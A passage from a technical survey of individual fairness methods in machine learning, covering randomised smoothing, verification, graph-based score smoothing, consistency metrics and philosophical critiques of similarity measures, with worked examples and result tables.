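Yeom and Fredrikson then combined the two ideas. For each data set they trained a simple linear model, used its weights (scaled to average 1) as the similarity measure, and smoothed a neural network to be fair under that measure. Features with little weight in the linear model received a lot of noise, so they had little effect on the smoothed network.

The unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the linear model's on three of the data sets: Adult, COMPAS and a Chicago police list that rates people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The network therefore had little extra accuracy to lose on these. On the fourth task, detecting epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings, the network was far more accurate, at 96.6% against the linear model's 82.2%. With Gaussian smoothing, its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of 96.6% under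 the $p=1$ and $p=2$ measures.

The high accuracy figures are based on the most common answer, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The accuracy measure that matches the guarantee is the average share of copies that get the correct answer, which Yeom and Fredrikson also measured. The guarantee may also be quite loose. Each brain recording has 178 readings, so with an average weight of 1, two recordings that differ by 0.006 units in every reading are more than 1 apart under the $p=1$ measure. At that distance, the condition allows any difference in treatment.

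In practice, nobody can compute the exact share, so Yeom and Fredrikson estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per person. For a yes-or-no model and $n$ copies, the probability that a given pair exceeds its permitted difference by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $4e^{-n\epsilon^2}$. With 100,000 copies and a tolerance of one percentage point, this bound is about 0.00018. With 10,000 copies, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing at that tolerance. Even with exact shares, the theorem covers only a single trained model, so it doesn't guarantee that a person's score will stay the same if the lender retrains it.

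### Similar faces in a generative model

Weighted distances suit tables of numbers better than photographs. Changing someone's skin tone in a picture alters thousands of pixels, and no simple formula on pixels distinguishes that change from swapping in a different person. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) therefore introduce LASSI, a method that measures similarity inside a generative model.

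The generative model, Glow, converts a picture into a list of numbers, its *latent code*, and can convert the code back into the same picture. Peychev and colleagues average the codes of faces labelled as pale, subtract the average for the other faces, and get a direction $a$ in which faces become paler. For a person with code $z$, the similar people are all the faces on a short line:

$$S = \{\,z + t\,a : |t| \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

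LASSI then tries to prove that everyone on this line gets the same answer.

1. A network converts each code into 512 numbers. During training, a penalty pulls the results for faces on the same line together.
2. *Centre smoothing* adds noise along the line and finds the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. It also gives a radius $d_{cs}$ such that the smoothed result for every face on the line lies within $d_{cs}$ of this person's.
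3. Randomised smoothing of the final classifier gives a second radius, $d_{rs}$, within which the most common answer stays the same.
4. If $d_{cs} < d_{rs}$, LASSI certifies the person.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on sampling, so each has a small chance of error, and the chance that the certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the two. LASSI can use the most common answer because it certifies people one at a time and does not certify those too close to a boundary.

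Peychev and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities and on FairFace, a racially balanced data set. The certified columns give the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeded.

| Task | What may vary | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary certified | LASSI accuracy | LASSI certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Pale skin | 86.3% | 0.6% | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| Smiling | Pale skin, youth and blond hair | 86.2% | 0.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
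| Earrings | Pale skin | 81.3% | 24.3% | 85.0% | 98.5% |
| Over or under 30 | Black or not | 69.0% | 5.7% | 72.0% | 95.0% |
| Nine age groups | Black or not | 42.2% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 65.9% |

The ordinary model's 0.6% is the share of cases in which the proof succeeded, and the model may have treated others fairly too. On the earrings task, LASSI was almost four points more accurate, and Peychev and colleagues think the fairness penalty also acted as useful regularisation. Certifying one picture takes up to six seconds.

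The choice of direction has a large effect on these figures. When Peychev and colleagues tried a direction taken from a linear classifier that recognises pale skin, the share of certified pictures rose from 0.6% to 34.0% for the ordinary smiling model, which had no fairness training, and from 12.2% to 90.3% for a model trained on extra synthetic faces. They also warn that Glow may leave out faces that a human observer would call similar, so a certificate may not hold for real people.

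### Checking a network without adding noise

Smoothing gives a guarantee about a new model built from the original one. Other researchers examine the original network directly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how they usually do this. They place two copies of the network side by side, give each copy the data for one of two similar people, and check whether the outputs can differ by more than a set amount.

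Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, search over every possible pair of similar people for

$$\delta_{\max} = \max_{d(x',x'') \le \epsilon} |f(x') - f(x'')|.$$

The method bounds each neuron's curve above and below with straight-line pieces. This turns the search into a *mixed-integer linear programme*, which is like the linear programme in the 2012 proposal except that some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver produces an upper limit on $\delta_{\max}$ that tightens as it runs, so stopping it early still gives a valid guarantee. The results confirmed that deleting sensitive features isn't enough. In networks trained without those features, the certified limit for people only 0.25 apart was more than half the scale.

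Benussi and colleagues call Yeom and Fredrikson's guarantees weak. That is reasonable for the sampled version, which can fail with some small probability, but the exact smoothed model meets the condition for every pair. Adding noise also works on networks far too large for an exhaustive search. Training with this search took Benussi and colleagues about three hours per network on average, for networks with two layers of at most 64 neurons each.

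In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) argue that checking fairness for every possible person wastes effort on unrealistic cases, such as a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They instead check real people and populations close to the data, using *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of inputs through the network at once.

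Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this technique with a tiny network that amounts to

$$y = 1 - 0.1\max(0,\,x_1 + 6x_2) - 0.1\max(0,\,x_1 - 6x_2).$$

If $x_1$ runs from 0 to 8 and $x_2$ from −1 to 1, each sum in brackets lies between −6 and 14. Each maximum therefore lies between 0 and 14, and $y$ between −1.8 and 1. The true minimum is only −0.6, because the two sums can't both be 14. The interval method is fast and never misses a violation, but it can give a much wider range than the network can produce, and the excess tends to grow with the network's size.

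Wicker and colleagues reduce the excess by penalising wide ranges during training. They tested this on American census data by predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. The last column gives a proven upper limit on the average difference in score between a person and the similar person the model treats most differently. The limit holds for any population close to the data.

| Training | Accuracy | Proven limit |
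|---|---|---|
| Delete the sensitive feature | 82.0% | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.995 |
| Penalty on each person's range | 77.1% | 0.130 |
| Strictest penalty | 72.5% | 0.042 |

A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, since scores can't differ by more than 1. SenSR reduced unfairness in its own tests, so its figure of 0.995 probably reflects the looseness of the method used to calculate it as well as the model. The strictest penalty gives a strong guarantee but lowers accuracy by nearly ten points.

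### Repairs and built-in guarantees since 2025

Much recent work uses a narrower definition, in which two people are similar only if they differ solely in a sensitive attribute. Under this definition, the verification tool *NNV3* (2026) can certify 87–89% of people in the Adult data, in less than a second each. The share falls when other features may also vary. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents a method that searches for violations, and it found some in networks already retrained to reduce bias. The method can sometimes prove that there are none, but networks often have too many paths for this to be practical.

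Ma and colleagues repair a trained network by first narrowing the range of internal values for similar people, then using a solver to find the smallest change to the final layer that gives consistent decisions. Across nine tests on four data sets, the average share of people whose decision depended on a sensitive attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, and accuracy fell by 2.27 points. The formal guarantee covers only the 100 people used for each repair and everyone similar to them.

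*Correct-By-Construction* uses noise during training instead of when the model makes a decision. It starts from a network with tiny random weights, which a verification program can prove fair. It then randomly replaces people's sensitive attributes during training so that, on average, no update favours one group. By contrast, when other researchers tried to verify 25 commonly used trained networks, they found fairness violations in 19 and couldn't determine whether the other six were fair.

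On data about law students, changing a student's recorded gender changed about 74% of an ordinary network's predictions but none of the new network's, and the new network was almost as accurate. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. The proof covers the average effect of small training steps, so the guarantee is weaker than the method's name suggests, although the tests found no violations. A lender could also meet this narrow definition of fairness exactly by deleting the sensitive attribute, but the model could still use proxies for it.

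*Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), which concerns the matching of trading orders, limits the network directly. After every training step, the algorithm caps how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the cap on layer $l$ is $\sigma_l$ and there are $K$ possible outcomes, the differences in their probabilities add up to at most

$$\sqrt{K}\,\Bigl(\prod_l \sigma_l\Bigr)\,\|s - s'\|.$$

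With two outcomes and every layer capped at 1, two people's chances can differ by at most 0.71 times the distance between them. With five layers capped at 2, the limit rises to about 23 times the distance, which rules out very little. The guarantee requires no sampling and covers every pair of people. But it uses straight-line distance, so a network within its caps can still give two savers different scores because of their postcodes.

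## Smoothing predictions across a network of similar people

Randomised smoothing has to query the model thousands of times about altered applicants, and SenSeI has to train the model. A firm that buys its scores from a supplier may be unable to do either. In *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, Petersen, Mukherjee, Sun and Yurochkin describe a method that needs only a finished list of scores and information about which people are similar. It treats each person as a node in a network, links similar people, and moves each person's score towards the scores of the people they are linked to.

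The links can come from a similarity measure $d$. Two people at most $\tau$ apart get a link of weight $W_{ij} = e^{-\theta d(x_i,x_j)^2}$, so closer pairs get stronger links. Pairs farther apart than $\tau$ get no link. Alternatively, a human reviewer can mark the pairs who deserve similar treatment, and each marked pair gets a link of weight 1.

### Three candidates for a programming job

If $\hat y_i$ is the model's original score for person $i$ and $f_i$ is the adjusted one, the method minimises

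$$\sum_i (f_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The first sum keeps the scores near the originals, and the second penalises differences across links. The second sum can also be written as $f^\top L f$, where $L = D - W$ is the *graph Laplacian* and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each person's links. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

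$$f = (I + \lambda L)^{-1}\,\hat y.$$

Petersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that chooses whom to show an advertisement for a Python programming job. It picks Charlie and Dave but leaves out Alice, who also knows Python. Suppose the three are equally similar, with links of weight 1, and that their original scores are 0 for Alice and 1 for each of the others. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

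and with $\lambda = 1$ the adjusted scores are 0.5 for Alice and 0.75 for Charlie and Dave. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Alice, Charlie, Dave | Change from the originals | Difference across links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

If the employer's threshold is 0.6, Alice still misses out. A stronger penalty would help her, since her score is $2\lambda/(1+3\lambda)$, which reaches 0.6 when $\lambda$ is 3. Charlie and Dave are then at 0.7. But the method never changes the total of the three scores, so it can raise Alice's only by lowering Charlie's and Dave's. With a threshold of 0.7, any $\lambda$ above 3 leaves all three below it, so they are treated the same but Alice is no better off.

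The method also doesn't identify which of the original scores was wrong. If the model had selected only Dave, smoothing would lower his score towards the other two, even if his was the correct one.

Alice's score also depends on who else applied. If Dave withdraws before the employer runs the method, she gets 0.33 instead of 0.5, although nothing about her or the model has changed. Timing matters too. To score a latecomer, the method holds everyone else's adjusted score fixed and computes

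$$f_{\text{new}} = \frac{\hat y_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_j W_j f_j}{1 + \lambda \sum_j W_j}.$$

A latecomer with an original score of 0 and links to all three candidates gets 0.5. If she had applied on time, the method would have adjusted all four scores together and given her 0.4.

### Why the fairness is only local

Local individual fairness applies the Lipschitz condition only to people who are already close:

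$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,d(x,x') \quad \text{whenever } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. The network penalty has a similar reach, because a pair without a link adds nothing to it. Two other candidates in the hiring example have no links to Alice, Charlie and Dave, so the penalty doesn't limit how far their scores may be from those of the other three.

Strictly, the method doesn't guarantee even the local condition. If Alice and Charlie are at distance zero, the condition requires equal scores, but their scores stay $1/(1+3\lambda)$ apart however large $\lambda$ is. What Petersen and colleagues prove concerns averages. As the number of people grows and the links cover shorter and shorter distances, the penalty (suitably scaled) approaches

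$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\,p(x)\,\bigr]$$

when distance is the ordinary straight-line kind. Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the slope of the score at $x$, and $p(x)$ measures how densely people are packed there. Lowering the penalty therefore lowers the average steepness, though a few people may still sit on a steep stretch. The proof also assumes that the score has no jumps to begin with, so it doesn't cover a decision made with a threshold.

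The factor $p(x)$ makes a steep slope count for more where people are densely packed. People with unusual combinations of features therefore get less protection, and members of a small minority may often be among them. A second version of the method uses a normalised Laplacian, which removes the factor and treats dense and sparse regions equally.

The 2012 condition covers every pair of people, and one reason to leave out the distant pairs is computing time. Petersen and colleagues compared the full condition with the network method on the word-rating task from the SenSR tests, using 663 ordinary words and 94 names that ought to get similar scores. To meet the full condition, they looked for the scores closest to the originals that kept all 286,146 pairs within their limits. This took seven minutes, while the network method took a fraction of a second. The number of pairs also grows with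 the square of the number of people.

The full condition also reduced accuracy more. At the settings examined most closely, the model was 89.4% accurate under the full condition and 95% accurate under the network method. The network method exceeded the full condition's limits for many pairs, but nearly all of these pairs were far apart, and none was a pair of names. Consistent with the theory, the original version of the network method made the names' scores more uniform overall, but the normalised version left a smaller gap between names typical of white Americans and names typical of black Americans.

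This is a good argument for rating words, where "nice" and "ugly" need very different scores, but it is weaker for loans. Suppose applicants fall into two clusters 0.3 apart, with no links between them. Under the full condition with a constant of 1, the two clusters' chances of a loan can differ by at most 30 percentage points. The local condition allows one cluster to get every loan and the other none. If one cluster contains most of a minority, dropping the limits on distant pairs also removes the 2012 theorem's cap on the gap between groups.

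### Biographies and online comments

The main tests used BERT, an early language model from Google, on the biographies and toxic comments from the SenSeI experiments. They again measured balanced accuracy and consistency under word swaps, but the biography swaps now included names as well as pronouns.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: consistency | Comments: accuracy | Comments: consistency |
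|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 84.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Network smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Network smoothing, normalised | 83.4% | 98.8% | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% | 79.1% | 77.3% |

On the comments, smoothing removed more than half of the inconsistency and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The smoothed predictions were both more consistent and more accurate than SenSeI's. On the biographies, they were more consistent than SenSeI's but slightly less accurate. Smoothing required no retraining, but it took more than three hours on a desktop computer for the largest set of comments.

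However, the set-up probably makes the method look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers put the altered copies into the same network as the originals before smoothing. They didn't label the copies for the method, but about 97% of the comments in the network were altered versions of others, and the similarity measure was learned from such alterations. A comment's closest neighbours were therefore likely to be its own variants, which the consistency test also compares it with. A lender's list of applicants contains no such copies. To get the same benefit, the lender would have to invent a version of each applicant with a different name or postcode and run the model on it.

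### A score that can't tell right from wrong

Swapping words works for text, but tables of applicants call for another test. The usual one is the *consistency score*, which compares each person's result with the results of their nearest neighbours. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, computes it as

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl|\,\hat y_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat y_j\,\Bigr|,$$

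where $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ people closest to person $i$, and $k$ is normally 5. If a lender approves someone and four of their five neighbours, that person's difference is 0.2.

When each person is compared with two neighbours, the original decisions about Alice, Charlie and Dave differ from their neighbours' average by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the consistency score is 0.33. Smoothing with $\lambda = 1$ and a threshold of 0.6 leaves the decisions and the consistency score unchanged. But if the employer calculates consistency from the graded scores instead of the decisions, it rises to 0.83, although Alice is still rejected.

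The formula doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. An employer who rejects all three candidates gets a perfect 1. Reversing every decision leaves a model's consistency unchanged, because each person's difference from their neighbours stays the same size. If a model is right about 90% of applicants, the reversed model is right about only 10% but gets the same score. A model that predicts every outcome correctly can score below 1, because two people with nearly identical records don't always both repay.

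*Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024) proposes a stricter requirement, *robust individual fairness*. Similar people must receive predictions that match each other and the same true outcome, even after someone deliberately tampers with the inputs. Rejecting all three Python programmers would violate this requirement if they were qualified. As with equalised odds, checking this requires the true outcomes, which a lender rarely has in full.

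### Comparing each person with their neighbours' average

Zhao and Ng turned a version of the consistency score into a penalty for use during training. They call the property *local predictive consistency*. Each person's *residual* is the difference between their score and a weighted average of the scores around them:

$$r_i = f_i - \sum_j P_{ij} f_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}}{\sum_k W_{ik}}.$$

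The penalty is the average of the squared residuals. Closer neighbours count for more in the average, and people count among their own neighbours.

For the original hiring scores, the average around each candidate is 0.67. Alice's residual is −0.67, and Charlie's and Dave's are 0.33. The residuals show that Alice is the outlier and that her score is the low one, whereas a list of pairs would show only that she differs from Charlie and from Dave. This partly meets the demand from Ben-David and colleagues that a fairness criterion identify who has been harmed. But it works only if the neighbours' scores are right. If the model undervalues nearly everyone in a neighbourhood, the one person it scored correctly will have the largest residual.

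Differences in opposite directions can also cancel. Zhao and Ng give the example of a person who scores 0.5 and has two neighbours who score 0 and 1. The neighbours average 0.5, so the residual is zero, even though the person's score differs from each of theirs by 0.5. To check that their penalty did more than produce such cancellation, they measured the average difference between linked people. At the strongest setting, this difference fell by 25% on the Adult income data and by 68% on COMPAS.

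The loss of accuracy differed greatly between the two. *AUC* in this table is the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome (a high income or a new offence) above a random person who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Agreement is the consistency score for yes-or-no predictions, using five neighbours.

| Penalty strength | Adult: AUC | Adult: agreement | COMPAS: AUC | COMPAS: agreement |
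|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.877 | 89.3% | 0.674 | 88.0% |
| 5 | 0.877 | 91.2% | 0.673 | 91.1% |
| 50 | 0.872 | 92.2% | 0.627 | 97.1% |
| 500 | 0.874 | 94.7% | 0.618 | 99.0% |

On Adult, the model became more consistent with almost no loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, a mild penalty also reduced accuracy very little, but the strongest one removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The worst model in the table has the best score in the last column.

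A light penalty can improve predictions. On employee salary data, the weakest settings reduced both the typical error and the differences between similar employees, as one would expect if the original model had overfitted slightly. Zhao and Ng also tried a version that concentrates on the largest residuals. At one strength, it cut the share of employees with a residual above 0.05 from 7.6% to 1.3%, but raised the average error in predicted salary by a third.

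It is less clear that the new penalty beats the 2021 one. When Zhao and Ng trained a model on Adult with the ordinary graph Laplacian as the penalty, its balanced accuracy was 73.5% and 18.0% of people were outside the tolerance, almost the same as with their own penalty. On several other data sets their penalty preserved more accuracy, but the Laplacian had usually smoothed the scores further. Zhao and Ng don't claim that either penalty is better overall.

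Someone with no neighbours has a residual of zero because there is nobody to compare them with, so the zero is not evidence of fair treatment. Such people made up 1.5% of the Adult test data and a quarter of a small medical data set. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting their share separately.

Different consistency measures also identify different people as treated unlike their neighbours. Zhao and Ng compared their residual for each person with how well that person's yes-or-no prediction matched those of their neighbours. The two rankings of people had correlations between about 0.15 and 0.36 on Adult, and close to zero for many of the COMPAS models. One COMPAS defendant had the same label as all five neighbours, so the yes-or-no measure showed no inconsistency, but the defendant's predicted probability was 96% and the residual was among the largest 0.3%. This defendant received the same result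 as similar people if the court uses only the label, but a different one if the judge reads the probability.

### Adding links for groups

Network smoothing can also be used to pursue group fairness. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, build one network that links each person to their nearest neighbours, and another with an extra node for each group. The second network links every member to their group's node and the group nodes to each other, which should draw the groups' average scores together. A mixed network combines both kinds of link.

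The scores then spread through the network in rounds:

$$f^{(t)} = (I - \alpha\Delta)\,f^{(t-1)},$$

where $\Delta$ is a rescaled graph Laplacian and $\alpha$ sets how far the scores move. For Alice, Charlie and Dave, $\Delta$ is half of $L$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the first round changes their scores from 0, 1 and 1 to 0.3, 0.85 and 0.85, and after five rounds they are 0.63, 0.68 and 0.68. Unlike the 2021 method, this one has no term that holds scores near the originals, so the number of rounds decides how much of the model's information survives.

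Even if the group nodes make the average scores equal, approval rates may differ. If both members of one group score 0.5 and the two members of the other score 0.2 and 0.8, the averages match. But if approval requires a score of at least 0.6, nobody in the first group is approved, while half of the second group is.

The researchers started from a logistic regression, a simple standard model, and selected the version of each network that best combined accuracy with both kinds of fairness. The protected attribute was age in the German credit data, race in COMPAS and sex in Adult. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

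| Data and network | Accuracy | Gap between groups in positive predictions | Average difference from neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, none | 79.3% | 26.3 points | 34.9 points |
| German, neighbours | 77.6% | 13.1 | 30.4 |
| German, mixed | 77.7% | 27.2 | 32.2 |
| COMPAS, none | 95.5% | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS, neighbours | 95.0% | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS, mixed | 95.7% | 12.3 | 7.0 |
| Adult, none | 80.5% | 6.6 | 7.3 |
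| Adult, neighbours | 80.9% | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Adult, mixed | 82.1% | 17.2 | 14.9 |

On the German data, linking neighbours halved the gap between age groups, apparently because people's neighbours often belonged to the other group. On the Adult data, the same network more than doubled both individual and group unfairness. The mixed network, which was meant to reduce both, widened the group gap on all three data sets. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues nevertheless recommend neighbour networks for reducing both kinds of bias. They support this with summary figures presented as averages over all the data sets, but those figures match the German results alone.

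Two other results need caution. An accuracy of 95% on COMPAS is far above the 72.5% that *Correct-By-Construction* reports for an ordinary network, so one of the 95 features may have revealed the outcome. The network with only group links reduced the gap on Adult to 1.7 points, but its accuracy was 73.4%. Predicting a low income for everybody would be about 75% accurate and leave no gap.

### When nobody has compared most of the pairs

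All these methods assume that the links are known. Judging every pair among 10,000 applicants would take about 50 million comparisons. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small number of known similar pairs and uses an algorithm to propose more. The method works on data that already form a network, such as research papers that cite each other, and alternates between two phases.

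1. Train a model to classify the nodes, with a graph Laplacian penalty on the pairs known to be similar.
2. Use the model's internal representations to predict which other pairs are similar. Add the most likely ones to the list, along with some pairs chosen at random.

The random pairs are included because the predictor on its own proposes links almost entirely among people who already have at least one. With the random pairs included, more than 40% of the nodes in the final similarity network were new.

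Salganik and colleagues ran 15 rounds on each of six data sets. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. They measured bias as the Laplacian penalty on the test data, using the full similarity information that the method hadn't been given. This penalty depends on the size of the network, so bias figures are comparable only within the same row.

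| Data | F1: no penalty | F1: known pairs only | F1: FairExpand | Bias: no penalty | Bias: known pairs only | Bias: FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 32,624 | 8,021 | 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 62,277 | 8,982 | 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10,506 | 906 | 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2,094 | 1,526 | 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 360 | 239 | 261 |
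| Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 111 | 126 | 77 |

On Citeseer, FairExpand reduced bias by almost a third without lowering accuracy. On Coauthor it removed 91% of the bias, but the penalty on known pairs alone removed 75% and gave an F1 score ten points higher than FairExpand's. FairExpand ranked first on five of the six data sets by the researchers' own combined measure, which gives 70% of the weight to preserving accuracy.

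The bias figure has the same flaw as the consistency score, because a model that gives every node the same output has a bias of zero. One rival method came close to this on Cora, with a bias of 0.00 and an F1 of 0.37. FairExpand's random links may produce a milder form of the same effect. Most random pairs aren't similar, so penalising their differences makes the model's outputs more alike for everyone, including people who really are similar. On Coauthor, adding the random pairs cut the bias from 5,141 to 2,780 but lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.78.

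Salganik and colleagues calculated all of these similarities from the nodes' features, without human judgement, then kept the pairs above a cut-off and gave the method a random sample of those pairs. An algorithm could plausibly reconstruct a formula from examples of its results, but loan officers' judgements about which applicants are alike may not follow any formula. An early mistake could also spread, since each round trains on the links that previous rounds added.

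## Who counts as similar: measures that can excuse any model

Network smoothing, SenSeI and randomised smoothing all need someone to supply a similarity measure. If the measure is badly chosen, a smoothed model can meet the Lipschitz condition and still treat people unfairly. Räz describes two ways to exploit this. A decision-maker can keep a reasonable measure and rearrange the scores, or pick a measure under which every model meets the condition. He calls both *gerrymandering*, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour one party.

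### Rearranging four applicants' scores

Suppose an employer scores job applicants from 0 to 1 and interviews everyone with at least 0.5. The scores are a good guide to suitability, so the distance between two applicants is the difference between their original scores. A manager wants to change who gets an interview without breaking the Lipschitz condition.

One of Räz's methods, a *local contraction*, could give everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4 and lower all higher scores by 0.1. Another, *folding*, could reverse the order of the people between 0.5 and 0.6 and lower everyone above them by 0.2. Folding turns a score $s$ into

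$$\varphi(s) = \begin{cases} s & s < 0.5, \\ 1 - s & 0.5 \le s \le 0.6, \\ s - 0.2 & s > 0.6. \end{cases}$$

| Applicant | Original score | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nadia | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Owen | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Quinn | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Petra, Nadia and Owen all get interviews under the original scores. Contraction excludes Owen, and folding excludes Nadia. Neither method widens the gap between any two applicants' scores, so both new sets of scores meet the Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1. The manager could have excluded Owen openly by raising the cut-off, but no cut-off on the original scores would give Owen an interview and exclude Nadia.

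These methods can also target a group. Suppose 40% of group A but only 10% of group B score between 0.4 and 0.5, spread evenly over that range, and 20% of each group score higher. The contraction lowers group A's average by 0.04 and group B's by 0.025, so A loses 0.015 more than B. Folding the same range lowers the averages by 0.08 and 0.05, which doubles A's extra loss to 0.03.

A contraction is a kind of smoothing, and Räz notes that it can arise innocently, for example when a developer normalises scores. Checking whether the applicants' ranking has changed would reveal the fold but could miss a contraction. Both methods disadvantage a group only if its scores are distributed differently from other groups' scores, and comparing group averages before and after would expose them.

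### A measure that puts everyone far apart

A decision-maker who controls the measure can meet the condition without changing any scores. For example, the measure could put two people at distance 0 if all their features are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. If the features include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a photograph, everyone is 1 apart from everyone else. Two people's chances can never differ by more than 1, so every possible rule meets the condition.

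Nadia and Owen might have the same degree, experience and references, but application numbers 1047 and 1048. If the similarity measure treats applicants with different numbers as completely different, the employer can give Nadia a 100% chance of the job and Owen no chance, and still call the rule individually fair.

A less blatant measure can have the same effect. Suppose it adds 0.05 for each trivial detail on which two applicants differ, such as their browser or the font of their résumé. Two equally qualified people who differ on 20 such details are then 1 apart. Räz traces the problem to the weight that a measure puts on features that distinguish individuals. (A decision-maker could also use the distance between the model's own outputs, under which every model is fair.)

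Räz also considers tying similarity to the outcome. Under his *absolute individual fairness*, people with the same probability of repaying must get the same prediction. But with detailed features, hardly any two people have exactly the same probability. A borrower with an 80.1% chance of repaying and one with an 80.2% chance count as different, so the lender may approve one and refuse the other.

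He would keep the demand that decision-makers state their assumptions about fairness openly, and would combine individual fairness with group criteria. Where ranking matters, he suggests also requiring models to preserve people's order. That would prevent the fold if the original order was right. Preventing the contraction would also require a lower limit on differences in treatment, which Eva's base rate tracking provides, but only for groups.

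### Treating everyone equally badly

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that similar treatment can't define fairness, even when nobody manipulates the measure of similarity. He gives examples of college software that recommends rejecting every applicant, and of a tool for predicting reoffending whose makers raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, but a capable student or a low-risk defendant can still reasonably complain.

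A defender could answer that the complaint concerns justice, not fairness. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this distinction with a remark by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After a campus protest in the 1960s, he reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Fleisher replies that nobody would correct a rejected student who called the software unfair. He adds that if fairness did permit such treatment, it would be a poor guide to building ethical systems.

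The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on how people use a word. Still, other checks would catch both examples. Software that rejects every applicant is useless to a college, and a calibration test would reveal the inflated risk scores. If the makers raise a group of defendants' scores from 20% to 50%, only a fifth of those defendants will reoffend. The objection therefore works against using similar treatment as a complete definition of fairness, but not against using it as one requirement among several, as Fleisher recommends.

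### Moral judgements that come before the measure

Fleisher then compares two universities whose software learns from past admissions decisions. The first has favoured white applicants, and its software accurately predicts who will succeed there, partly because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Like the college in Binns's example, the second adds points to black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and access to preparation is unequal.

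Each university can write down a measure under which its software treats similar people alike. Fleisher thinks the first university's software is clearly worse, but we can't use the Lipschitz condition to explain why. Someone has to decide which uses of race are fair before building the measure, so defining fairness by the measure is circular. Fleisher also notes a drawback of methods such as SenSR. They require the score to stay the same when a person's race changes, so they would classify the second university's adjustment as unfair.

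The measure is still useful for applying judgements consistently, which partly answers the circularity objection. Once the second university has decided how many points to add, the condition can be used to find applicants whom its software treats inconsistently with that decision. Fleisher accepts this use. Group criteria also require prior judgements, because someone must choose the groups and the statistic to equalise. Circularity alone is therefore no reason to prefer group criteria.

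Fleisher's more practical objection is that the people who judge similarity may be biased. Researchers often propose asking people which cases are similar and averaging the answers. Suppose each judge makes random errors of about 0.1 and also overstates the distance between two borrowers by 0.05 because one has a foreign-sounding name. Averaging 100 independent judges cuts the random error to about 0.01 but leaves the 0.05 bias unchanged. He recommends also checking group statistics, which can reveal a bias that is invisible in any one comparison.

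### When a better test score doesn't break the tie

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. He imagines Adele, who can't choose between working for a charity and becoming an assistant professor. A friend offers her $20 to take the academic job, and she still can't choose. If the two jobs had been exactly equally good, the $20 should have settled her choice. Philosophers call it *insensitivity to sweetening* when a small improvement to one option doesn't settle a choice.

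An admissions committee can face the same difficulty. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide between them, and it still can't after Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points.

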